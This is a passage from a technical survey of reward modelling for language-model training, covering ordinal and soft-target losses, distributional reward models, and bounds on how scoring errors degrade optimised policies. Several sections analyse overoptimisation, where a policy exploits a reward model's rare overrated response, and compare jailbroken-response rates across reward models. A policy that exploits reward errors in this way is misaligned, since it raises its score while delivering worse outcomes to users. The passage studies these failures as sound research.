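Symmetric thresholds (for example, ±1 and ±3) led by about two points on RewardBench and one on RM-Bench. With free thresholds, the same likelihood did worse than fixed weights on both benchmarks. Learning the thresholds from data doesn't seem to be enough by itself, and requiring them to be symmetric mattered more than whether the values were learned or fixed.

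Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the ordinal likelihood with the plain logistic loss for one model. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 with the logistic loss to 282 with the ordinal likelihood, and the average size of the score difference on misordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. They interpret the second change as far less severe errors. But a penalty on the thresholds can shrink all the scores, which would reduce this average without changing the order of any pair. Dividing the average by the typical score difference on correctly ordered pairs would have separated the two explanations.

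The ordinal model also predicted the strength of preferences on 448 held-out pairs. It chose the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. Models trained with the fixed rules, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Two of those three models chose the exact grade less often than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven grades. The later fitting was therefore probably flawed, and the comparison may overstate the benefit of joint training.

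### Soft targets as estimates of agreement

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that grades must satisfy to be used as soft targets. Let $Z$ be the number between 0 and 1 assigned to a judge's grade. For every pair of responses, the average of $Z$ over judges must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. The soft-target loss is linear in $Z$, so with unlimited data only this average matters, and any set of grades that satisfies the condition leads to the same scores as two-way choices.

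The advantage appears when data is limited, because finer grades are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A two-way label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If judges can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, and they choose 1 with probability 0.6 and the tie with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. If they can give a grade of exactly 0.8, the variance can fall to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels like these lower a standard measure of how easily a class of models can overfit.

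Judges don't naturally grade this way. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a corrected spelling mistake, the condition requires a target near 1, but most judges would call the corrected response slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest telling judges that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Under that instruction, the grade is an estimate of agreement, whereas using it to set a margin or weight assumes that it measures importance.

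Liu and colleagues simulated the labels. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to compute a probability for each pair, then drew labels with two, three or five levels that satisfied the condition. They trained two small models on each version, with five runs per setting. The next table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on RewardBench, which has a different distribution.

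| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Finer labels barely changed in-distribution accuracy but raised out-of-distribution accuracy by about five points, mostly because they included ties. These labels met the condition by construction. They came from a model that then topped the RewardBench ranking, so part of the improvement may come from small models learning to imitate a strong one, and grades from people could well help less.

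A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged, and larger shares had no consistent effect. The same quarter share had a much larger effect on Gemma's predictive loss, measured against the simulated probabilities, which fell from 6.48 to 0.60. This suggests that ties stopped the score differences from growing far too large. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

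### What happens when the targets move to other pairs

Soft targets could help simply because they are softer than ordinary labels, or because the right pairs get the softer targets. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They gave each of 99,926 training pairs a target between 0.905 and 0.995 and trained reward models under three conditions. The first kept each target with its own pair, the second shuffled the targets among pairs from the same source, and the third gave every pair the average target for its source. They compared these models with one trained on ordinary labels.

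Lin and colleagues repeated this with five losses and three random seeds. They used the logistic loss, NormBT, BSR (which penalises large total rewards in a batch), APLOT (which sets a margin for each pair during training) and DARM (which adds a term that makes scores depend more on the prompt).

In all 15 combinations of loss and condition, ranking accuracy on new prompts stayed within one percentage point of the reference. The average size of the score differences did not. The table gives it as a fraction of the reference model's:

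| Loss | Average target | Original targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.829 | 0.896 | 0.818 |
| NormBT | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.858 |
| BSR | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.831 |
| APLOT | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.827 |
| DARM | 0.778 | 0.911 | 0.832 |

Training always preserved the most when each pair kept its own target. Average targets preserve less partly because they lower the average score difference that the model is trained to produce. Targets of 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to score differences of 2.31 and 4.60, which average 3.45, but two targets of 0.95 correspond to differences of 2.94 each. Shuffling leaves the average unchanged, so its effect must come from which pairs receive which targets. The high targets were originally mostly on pairs that were easy for the reference model. With the logistic loss, that model ordered 90% of pairs correctly in the half with higher targets and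 57% in the other half. Shuffling gives some easy pairs low targets and some hard pairs high ones, and a network that shares its parameters across pairs can't fit such a pattern well.

Larger score differences aren't necessarily more accurate. With the logistic loss, about an eighth of the increase in magnitude over shuffled targets was on pairs that the reference model ordered incorrectly. To compare the quality of the predicted probabilities, Lin and colleagues divided each model's scores by a constant fitted on separate prompts and then measured the predictive loss. Models trained with the logistic loss had a predictive loss of 0.5135 with the original targets, 0.5145 with shuffled targets and 0.5142 with ordinary labels. The original targets gave a lower predictive loss than shuffled ones under all five training losses, but every confidence interval for the difference included zero.

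Softening the labels also changed how strongly the scores reacted to edits in length and tone. With the logistic loss and APLOT, average targets dampened these reactions more than the original targets did, but with NormBT they dampened them less. A developer therefore can't assume that a softening method will have the same effect under another loss.

The targets came from a simple model fitted to the same kind of text representations that the reward models started from, so the study doesn't show whether human grades would add anything new. Lin and colleagues also didn't train any policies on the scores. A developer could offset a uniform reduction in magnitude by tuning $\beta$, but could not have detected from ranking accuracy alone that the magnitudes had changed.

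## Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model trained with an ordinal likelihood still gives each response a single score. Some reward models instead output a distribution over scores for each response, which lets them distinguish a response that every judge finds fairly good from one that some judges love and others hate.

Such a distribution can be wide because judges disagree, because a single judge would give a different rating next week, or because the model has had too little data to know the rating. More data reduces only the third kind of uncertainty, which is called epistemic. The other two are called aleatoric. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) aims to model only aleatoric uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise intend the spread to represent hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data. The cause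 matters to developers because disagreement might call for a more cautious answer, while a lack of data calls for more judgments.

### Elicited properties

Suppose a reward model predicts a number $s$ for a response that a judge rates $y$, and training minimises the average of a loss $L(s,y)$. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the prediction for each response is whatever number minimises the expected loss over its ratings. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*, say that a loss elicits a property $\Gamma$ if, for every distribution $p$ of ratings,

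$$\Gamma(p) = \arg\min_s\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[L(s,y)\big].$$

The squared loss $(s-y)^2$ elicits the mean, because its expected value has derivative $2(s-\mathbb{E}[y])$. For the absolute loss $|s-y|$, the derivative is the share of ratings below $s$ minus the share above it, so the minimum is at the median. The quantile loss weights the two directions differently:

$$L_\tau(s,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-s) & \text{if } y\ge s,\\ (1-\tau)\,(s-y) & \text{if } y<s.\end{cases}$$

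With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss for predicting too high is nine times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount. The average loss is lowest at the 10th percentile, the point with a tenth of the ratings below it. If the model outputs a distribution $q$ instead of a number, developers can use the log loss $-\log q(y)$, which is lowest on average when $q = p$.

No loss elicits the variance. If one did, a prediction of 0 would minimise the expected loss both for a response that everyone rates 9 and for one that everyone rates 1. It would then also minimise the average of the two expected losses, which is the expected loss for a response that half the judges rate 9 and half rate 1. But that response has a variance of 16. Finocchiaro and colleagues note that the same limitation applies to conditional value at risk, the average over a given share of the worst outcomes. A model with two outputs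 can provide the variance indirectly by predicting the mean rating and the mean squared rating.

### A steady response and a divisive one

Suppose every judge gives response P a rating of 6 on a scale from 1 to 9, while 60% of judges give response Q a 9 and 40% give it a 1. The last column of the table gives the probability of P after KL-regularised training on the scores, if P and Q are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 1$.

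| Training loss | Learned score | P | Q | Higher score | Probability of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on ratings | Mean | 6 | 5.8 | P | 0.55 |
| Absolute loss on ratings | Median | 6 | 9 | Q | 0.05 |
| Quantile loss, $\tau = 0.1$ | 10th percentile | 6 | 1 | P | 0.99 |
| Logistic loss on comparisons | Log-odds | 0 | 0.41 | Q | 0.40 |

The judges are the same in every row. The log loss would recover both distributions in full, but a policy is trained to maximise one number per response, so the developers would still have to choose how to reduce each distribution to a number. The policy slightly favours P if they choose the mean and almost always writes Q if they choose the median.

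The scores also differ in how they respond to small changes in opinion. If Q's share of supporters rises from 60% to 63%, Q's mean rises to 6.04 and exceeds P's, while Q's median and 10th percentile stay the same. If the share falls to 49%, Q's median falls from 9 to 1.

### Exact and approximate minimisers

An elicited property describes the exact minimum of the loss, which training only approaches. For the squared loss, the excess over the minimum equals the squared distance from the mean, so an excess of 0.16 puts the prediction 0.4 from the mean. For the absolute loss, the same excess can allow a much larger error when judges are nearly evenly divided. If 51% rate a response 9 and 49% rate it 1, predicting 1 instead of the median, 9, raises the expected loss by only 0.16. Further training would still correct the mistake, because the excess for predictions far from the median stays above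 some positive amount.

For some losses, however, no excess is small enough. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, give an example that translates easily to comparisons. Suppose a system can declare response A better, declare B better, or refer the pair to a person. A wrong declaration costs 1 and a referral costs ¼, so a referral is best whenever the share $p$ of judges who prefer A is between ¼ and ¾. The model outputs a score difference $\Delta$, with a loss of $(1-\Delta)^2+|\Delta|$ for a vote for A and $(1+\Delta)^2+|\Delta|$ for a vote for B. The expected loss is

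$$1 + \Delta^2 - 2(2p-1)\Delta + |\Delta|,$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = 0$ exactly when $p$ is between ¼ and ¾. If the system refers a pair when $\Delta = 0$ and otherwise follows the sign of $\Delta$, the exact minimiser always leads to the best decision.

But suppose $p = 0.5$ and training stops at $\Delta = 0.001$. The excess loss is only about 0.001, yet the system declares A better, at an expected cost of ½ instead of ¼. The same happens for every positive $\Delta$, however small. Referring all pairs with $|\Delta|$ below 0.05 would fix this case but cause an error at $p = 0.76$, where the best $\Delta$ is 0.02 and the system should declare A better.

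Matching exact minimisers is therefore weaker than consistency. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that consistency implies matching, and this example shows that the converse is false. Khurana and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent for convex, differentiable losses with a single output, when there are finitely many possible labels and decisions. Their result doesn't cover the example, whose loss has a kink at zero. They also require that each label have a finite best prediction and that the set of best predictions be bounded. The logistic loss doesn't meet this requirement, because minimising it makes score differences grow without limit when judges are unanimous. Classification theory separately establishes that the logistic loss is consistent for a single pair. Earlier work showed that the two conditions are also equivalent for piecewise-linear losses.

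With two or more outputs, the equivalence can fail even for smooth, strongly convex losses. The theorem for single outputs therefore doesn't cover a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance, or a probability for each of nine ratings. For models with several outputs, it is sufficient that any two label distributions that share a best prediction also have the same set of best decisions, which is a stronger condition.

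### What pooled comparisons reveal about the spread

Most preference data consist of comparisons, which reveal much less about a distribution than ratings do. From comparisons of P and Q, developers learn only that 60% of judges prefer Q. A distributional reward model typically predicts this share by calculating the probability that a random draw from Q's distribution is higher than an independent draw from P's. The true distributions give 60%, but so does a model in which Q always scores 6, while P scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4. This model has the same loss as the true distributions, but it makes P the divisive response and reverses the order of the means, giving 6 for Q and 4.2 for P.

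Comparisons with other responses can rule out the second model. Suppose every judge gives response R a score of 8, so that R beats P every time but beats Q only 40% of the time. If Q had a fixed score that P sometimes exceeded, R would have to beat Q every time, because R always beats P. A divisive response sometimes loses to weak responses and sometimes beats strong ones, and a model can learn the spread from this pattern.

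Even so, the pattern doesn't show where the spread comes from, because judges who disagree with each other and judges who are each inconsistent can produce the same pooled shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues include both cases in their definition of hidden context. To tell these cases apart, developers need to ask the same person more than once. To measure the model's own uncertainty, they also need something other than a loss on pooled labels, such as the disagreement between several separately trained reward models.

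The assumption of independent draws causes another problem, because the same judge evaluates both responses. Suppose every judge rates a slightly worse version of Q exactly 0.1 lower than Q. All judges then prefer Q, but if the two scores were drawn independently from the true distributions, Q would score higher only 76% of the time. The true distributions therefore don't minimise the loss, and a flexible enough model would learn different ones.

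### Rules that penalise spread

Developers who want to avoid very bad responses can score each response by a low percentile of its distribution, which protects minorities in some cases. In the college example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, scoring by the 10th percentile of the true utilities would favour including the information about Pell Grants, as long as more than 10% of users were low-income students. But a percentile doesn't measure how many people are badly served. The 10th percentile gives Q a score of 1 whether 11% of judges rate it 1 or all of them do.

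Dorka uses an exponential utility, which takes the whole distribution into account:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big].$$

Here $r$ is a score drawn from the predicted distribution, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on low scores. Q has the same utility as a response that everyone rates 5.0 when $\lambda = 0.1$, or 1.9 when $\lambda = 1$.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes, but doesn't test, subtracting a multiple of the variance or entropy from the mean. A variance penalty also counts unusually good ratings against a response. If 60% of judges rate a response 6 and 40% rate it 9, its mean is 7.2 and its variance is 2.16. Subtracting the full variance leaves 5.04, below P's score of 6, even though no judge rates the response lower than P. The exponential utility avoids this mistake, because raising any rating raises the utility.

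### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context in ordinary comparisons. One version replaces the score of each response $y$ with a normal distribution that has mean $m(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The loss on a comparison is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{m(y^c)-m(y^r)}{\sqrt{s(y^c)^2+s(y^r)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Increasing either standard deviation moves the predicted preference toward 50%. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the loss unchanged, so the spread has meaning only relative to the differences between means.

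A normal distribution has only one peak, and its mean equals its median. If the model gave Q its true mean of 5.8 and its true standard deviation of 3.92, it would predict that 48% of judges prefer Q to P, but 60% do. The categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two peaks. Its loss is the negative log-probability that a score drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response, with ties counting as half.

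The first test used synthetic data with a known spread of utilities. Each alternative was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8 its utility was always $a$, and from 0.8 upward it was either $2a$ or 0, with equal probability. The average utility is always $a$, but an alternative at 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, the same as one at 0.4. Ordinary preference learning ranked alternatives by win probability, as the Borda result implies. Distributional preference learning correctly predicted a high variance for the alternatives above 0.8.

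The second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with $r^2$, the variance of the predicted means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance predicted within a response. $r^2$ would be 1 if the model predicted no variance within any response.

| Training labels | $r^2$, normal model | $r^2$, categorical model |
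|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models predicted relatively more spread when the labels mixed two criteria, although neither received any information about the criterion. This is good evidence that the spread responds to conflicting labels. But the two models give very different values of $1-r^2$ for the same data, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how much judges disagree.

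The models trained on both kinds of label then scored pairs of safe and jailbroken responses. The next table compares scoring by the mean with scoring by the 1st percentile.

| Reward model | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
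| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low percentile, not from predicting a distribution alone. When scored by their means, both distributional models preferred the jailbroken response more often than the ordinary model did. A jailbroken response tends to be both helpful and harmful, so it can have a high mean and a large spread. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a jailbroken response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 scores −1.5, while a safe response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 scores −0.2.

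These results are indirect evidence that the predicted spread matches disagreement in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues give one example of a jailbroken response with a larger predicted variance, but they don't systematically compare the predicted distributions with the actual disagreement about individual responses. The jailbreak rates were also measured on reward models, and a policy trained to maximize the 1st percentile might find other ways to raise it.

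### Quantile reward models

Dorka's quantile reward model learns from ratings. A frozen language model with 8 billion parameters, previously trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, turns each prompt and response into a list of features. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability, 19 linear layers each use these features to predict one percentile of the ratings, from the 5th to the 95th in steps of 5. Dorka trained each layer with the quantile loss on at most 60,000 ratings.

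A second network, called the gating network, reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight $g_m$, with the weights adding up to 1. It combines the percentiles level by level:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_{m} g_m\,Q_m(\tau),$$

where $Q_m(\tau)$ is the predicted $\tau$-quantile for attribute $m$. Dorka trained the weights on comparisons, using the logistic loss on the means of the combined distributions.

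Averaging quantiles removes disagreement between attributes, so the result is not a true mixture, although Dorka calls it one. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight. A true mixture would put half the probability at 1 and half at 0. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, so the response appears to have no spread. In the jailbreak experiments, the low percentile was meant to detect this conflict.

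The spread within an attribute also may not reflect disagreement among judges. The linear layers predict the same distribution for any two responses with the same features. If those responses differ in quality in a way the frozen network doesn't represent, the predicted distribution will be wide even if judges agree perfectly about each one. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response pairs to future work.

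On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2%, against 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features. ArmoRM, a similar model of the same size that predicts a single number for each attribute, scored 90.8%, so most of the gain didn't come from predicting distributions. Dorka suspects that the remaining difference comes from better handling of conflicting annotations, but a gap of 0.4 points in one comparison is weak evidence for that. RewardBench also tests only the means, not whether the percentiles are right.

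Dorka did train policies on the distribution, using reinforcement learning on Anthropic's prompts to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model. One copy's reward was the mean, and the other's was the exponential utility. The two policies ended with similar means, but the second had higher predicted 5th to 25th percentiles. Dorka concludes that the second, risk-averse policy writes fewer very poor responses. However, the percentiles came from the same reward model used to train both policies, so the result shows mainly that training raised the quantity it was designed to raise. If the reward model underestimates how often people dislike some kind of response, the policy could write more of those responses while its predicted percentiles improved.

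### Ordinal probabilistic reward models

The ordinal probabilistic reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* needs no new output layer. A prompt asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities of the nine digits as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1, form the distribution. Training uses comparisons. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

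$$-\log\sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t),$$

the negative log-probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating.

The loss gives no credit for ties. Suppose judges split evenly because they find two responses equally good. The loss is infinite if the model rates both 5 with certainty, but reaches its minimum of 0.693 if the model rates one response 5 and divides the other's probability equally between 1 and 9. The model can therefore learn a wide distribution even when nobody feels strongly about the pair. The categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues counts ties as half, so it reaches the same minimum with both responses at 5, although it would fit the divided distribution equally well.

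For a pair on which judges agree, the loss pushes the ratings apart. Moving a small probability $\epsilon$ from rating $k$ to $k+1$ for the chosen response raises the predicted preference by $\epsilon\,p_r(k)$, so the move never increases the loss and usually reduces it. The distributions therefore tend to shift toward the ends of the scale, and a narrow distribution near 9 may show only that a response won its comparisons. The paper treats variance as a measure of the model's confidence and multiple peaks as a sign of disagreement among annotators, but nothing in the loss keeps these two meanings separate.

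With a 32-billion-parameter language model, the reward model ranked responses more accurately than the same model trained with the logistic loss, by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks. The rule for reducing the distribution to a number had a much larger effect. Scoring each response by its most likely rating instead of its mean rating lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, because many responses received the same whole number and tied.

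A second training method, region flooding tuning, adds labels that classify responses as bad, normal or good, and shifts the predicted probability toward ratings of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 accordingly. To test calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into these three levels and compared the predicted probabilities with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The average gap fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, and accuracy rose from 81.0% to 90.9%. This test checks more than the order of the responses, but it assigns each response one correct level, so it doesn't show whether a prediction of 60% good and 40% bad matches a population of judges divided 60–40. The researchers didn't train a policy on either the means or the spread of the predicted ratings.

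Testing the predicted distributions directly would require many ratings of each response. If a predicted 10th percentile is right, about 10% of the ratings should fall below it, for divisive and uncontroversial responses alike. Developers could then train one policy on the mean and another on a low percentile, and ask people who had no part in training the reward model how often each policy's responses are unacceptable.

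## How errors in the scores become losses in behaviour

Developers usually measure a reward model's errors on responses from the reference policy or a similar one. But optimisation changes which responses users see, so an error that hardly matters among the reference policy's responses can affect most of the optimised policy's responses.

### One bad response in ten thousand

Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference policy writes a particular bad response with probability 1 in 10,000. This response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 10. Every other response has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores it exactly right.

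This reward model is excellent by the usual measures. Its mean squared error is $10^{-4}\times 10^2 = 0.01$. It misranks a pair only if exactly one of the two responses is the bad one, which happens in about 0.02% of pairs ($2\times 0.0001\times 0.9999$). If developers tested it on 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, they would have an 82% chance of finding no mistakes.

Best-of-N picks the bad response whenever it is among the $N$ candidates, which happens with probability $1-0.9999^N$. The table assumes that the true rewards of the other responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

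| $N$ | Probability of picking the bad response | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 6.69 | 0.37 |

The true reward peaks near $N = 100$. By $N = 10{,}000$ it has fallen below its value with no selection, although the learned score has risen at every step. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. A developer who could see only the learned score would choose the largest $N$.

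The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Suppose the reward model had instead given a score of −9 to an equally rare response worth 1. The mean squared error would again be 0.01, but selection would pick another response that is almost as good.

### A bound from squared error and coverage

Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be how many times as often the optimised policy writes $y$ as the reference policy does. As before, $e = r - r^*$ is the scoring error. Its average under the optimised policy is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

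$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C(\pi)\cdot\text{MSE}}.$$

The number $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]$ measures coverage, or how well the responses on which developers know the error represent those that the optimised policy writes. It is 1 when the optimised and reference policies are the same and grows as the optimised policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely writes, so a large $C$ means poor coverage.

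To get from errors to regret, compare the policy $\hat\pi$ that the learned scores select with the policy $\pi'$ that the true rewards would have selected from the same options. Write $V$ for the average true reward of a policy and $\hat V$ for its average learned score. Then

$$V(\pi')-V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi')-\hat V(\pi')\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi')-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

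The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest average score of all the options. The other two are average errors, so the inequality above applies to each:

$$V(\pi')-V(\hat\pi) \le \Big(\sqrt{C(\pi')}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\Big)\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

In best-of-N, a response's chance of being the final answer is at most its expected number of appearances among the candidates, $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. So $w \le N$, and therefore $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[w] \le N$. The regret compared with selecting by the true reward is then at most $2\sqrt{N\cdot\text{MSE}}$. To draw 100 times as many candidates with the same guarantee, a developer needs a mean squared error 100 times smaller.

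This guarantee is often far too loose. At $N = 100$ in the example, it allows a regret of 2, which is more than the range of true rewards, while the actual regret is 0.01. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the mean squared error would have to be below 0.000025. But the inequality for the average error can't be improved without further information. A policy that always writes the bad response has $C = 10{,}000$, and the formula gives $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01} = 10$, which is exactly that policy's average error.

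### What ranking errors can and cannot bound

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so Sriraman and Block measure error by $\varepsilon_{\text{order}}$, the share of misranked pairs, instead of squared error. They also measure performance by win rate against the reference policy instead of expected true reward. They were responding to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the older measures and found that best-of-N falls short of the best possible guarantee even with a well-chosen $N$. A variant that penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence, which equals $C(\pi)-1$, achieves that guarantee. In practice, according to Sriraman and Block, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the variant or needed fewer samples.

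Their basic lemma reweights pairs just as the squared-error bound reweights responses. If a policy generates no response more than $M$ times as often as the reference policy, its win rate according to the learned scores differs from its true win rate by at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{order}}$. For best-of-N, $M = N$. At $N = 100$ in the example, the difference is at most 0.02, a much tighter bound than the one from squared error. The actual difference is about 0.01.

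A good win rate also requires that the reference policy write good responses often enough for sampling to find them. Let $\pi'$ now be any policy that the developers would like to match. The part of its probability that lies out of reach at a cap of $M$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\max\Big(0,\tfrac{\pi'(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-M\Big)\Big].$$

If $\pi'$ gives half its probability to excellent responses that the reference policy writes once in 1,000, this is $0.5 - 100\times 0.001 = 0.4$ at $M = 100$, and it falls to zero at $M = 500$. Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most

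$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{order}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{order}}} + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{order}})}.$$

Drawing more candidates lowers the second term but raises the first, because scoring errors have more chances to affect which candidate is selected. Sriraman and Block also prove a matching lower bound. For any procedure that can only sample from the reference policy and look up scores, there is a problem on which its regret is at least on the order of $\min_M (M\varepsilon_{\text{order}} + \mathcal{E}_M)$. Best-of-N with the right $N$ is therefore as good as any such procedure, up to a logarithmic factor.

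The right $N$ depends on quantities that developers don't know, and the win rate falls if $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing $N$ candidates and choosing at random among the $N/M$ with the highest scores. With $M = 100$, this method picks the bad response in the example 1% of the time whether developers draw 1,000 candidates or 10,000, while ordinary best-of-10,000 picks it 63% of the time. Developers still have to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method unless someone needs performance that never declines as $N$ grows. Their study is theoretical and includes no tests on language models.

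None of this carries over to expected true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error and good coverage together can't guarantee a small loss of expected reward if rewards have no upper limit. Suppose a reward model gives the same top score to the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, but one in a hundred of these is worthless and the rest are worth $c$ each. Since they all score the same, a procedure that picks among them at random loses $0.01c$ on average. The ranking error is about 0.0001 whether $c$ is 1 or 1,000,000. In the full proof, the worthless responses are the ones the procedure is most likely to pick, so no other way of choosing among the top responses avoids the loss.

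The proof needs unbounded rewards. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are no ties, best-of-N picks the same candidate as it would with the true rewards, unless the scores misrank some pair among the $N$ candidates. The probability of such an error is at most $\tfrac12 N(N-1)\,\varepsilon_{\text{order}}$, so the expected loss of reward compared with ideal selection has the same bound. At $N = 10$ in the example, the bound is 0.009.

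The guarantee for win rate is better partly because win rate does not measure how bad a response is. If the bad response in the example had a true reward of −1,000 because it would injure someone, the win rate of best-of-100 would be the same, but the average true reward would be about −9. A guarantee on win rate therefore gives little protection against rare and very harmful responses.

### Weaker penalties in KL-regularised training

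A policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the size of an error as well as to the order. The optimal policy for the learned scores is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r^*+e)/\beta}$, so it is the optimal policy for the true rewards, $\pi^*$, with each response reweighted by $e^{e/\beta}$. The loss of true reward follows directly:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_r) = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(r^*,\,e^{e/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big]}.$$

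Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove an equivalent formula, written as a covariance under the reference policy. Weak penalties are dangerous because the error is divided by $\beta$ inside the exponent, so halving $\beta$ squares the factor by which an error multiplies a response's odds. For the bad response in the example, the factor is 148 at $\beta = 2$ and 22,026 at $\beta = 1$.

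| $\beta$ | Probability of the bad response after training | Average true reward, trained on learned scores | Average true reward, trained on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.535 | 0.541 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.255 | 0.582 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.000 | 0.656 |

A weaker penalty would help if the scores were right, as the last column shows. With the learned scores, it turns an almost harmless policy into one that nearly always writes the bad response.

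Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the impact of an imperfect reward increases exponentially as the penalty weakens. This is true of the odds but not always of the loss, which can't exceed the range of true rewards and can even be negative. Errors do damage when they overrate poor responses. In the earlier three-response example, the scorer that tripled every true reward had large errors, but they were largest for the best responses, so the covariance was positive. That scorer produced the policy with the highest average true reward.

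They also prove that if rewards are bounded, the loss is at most the product of the standard deviation of the true reward, the root mean squared error under the reference policy, and a constant that depends on $\beta$. They use this bound to justify ensembles, in which developers average the scores of several reward models. With $n$ models, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But the theorem requires each model to be right on average, so that the errors cancel. If ten models learned from the same data to overrate the same response by 10, their average also overrates it by 10.

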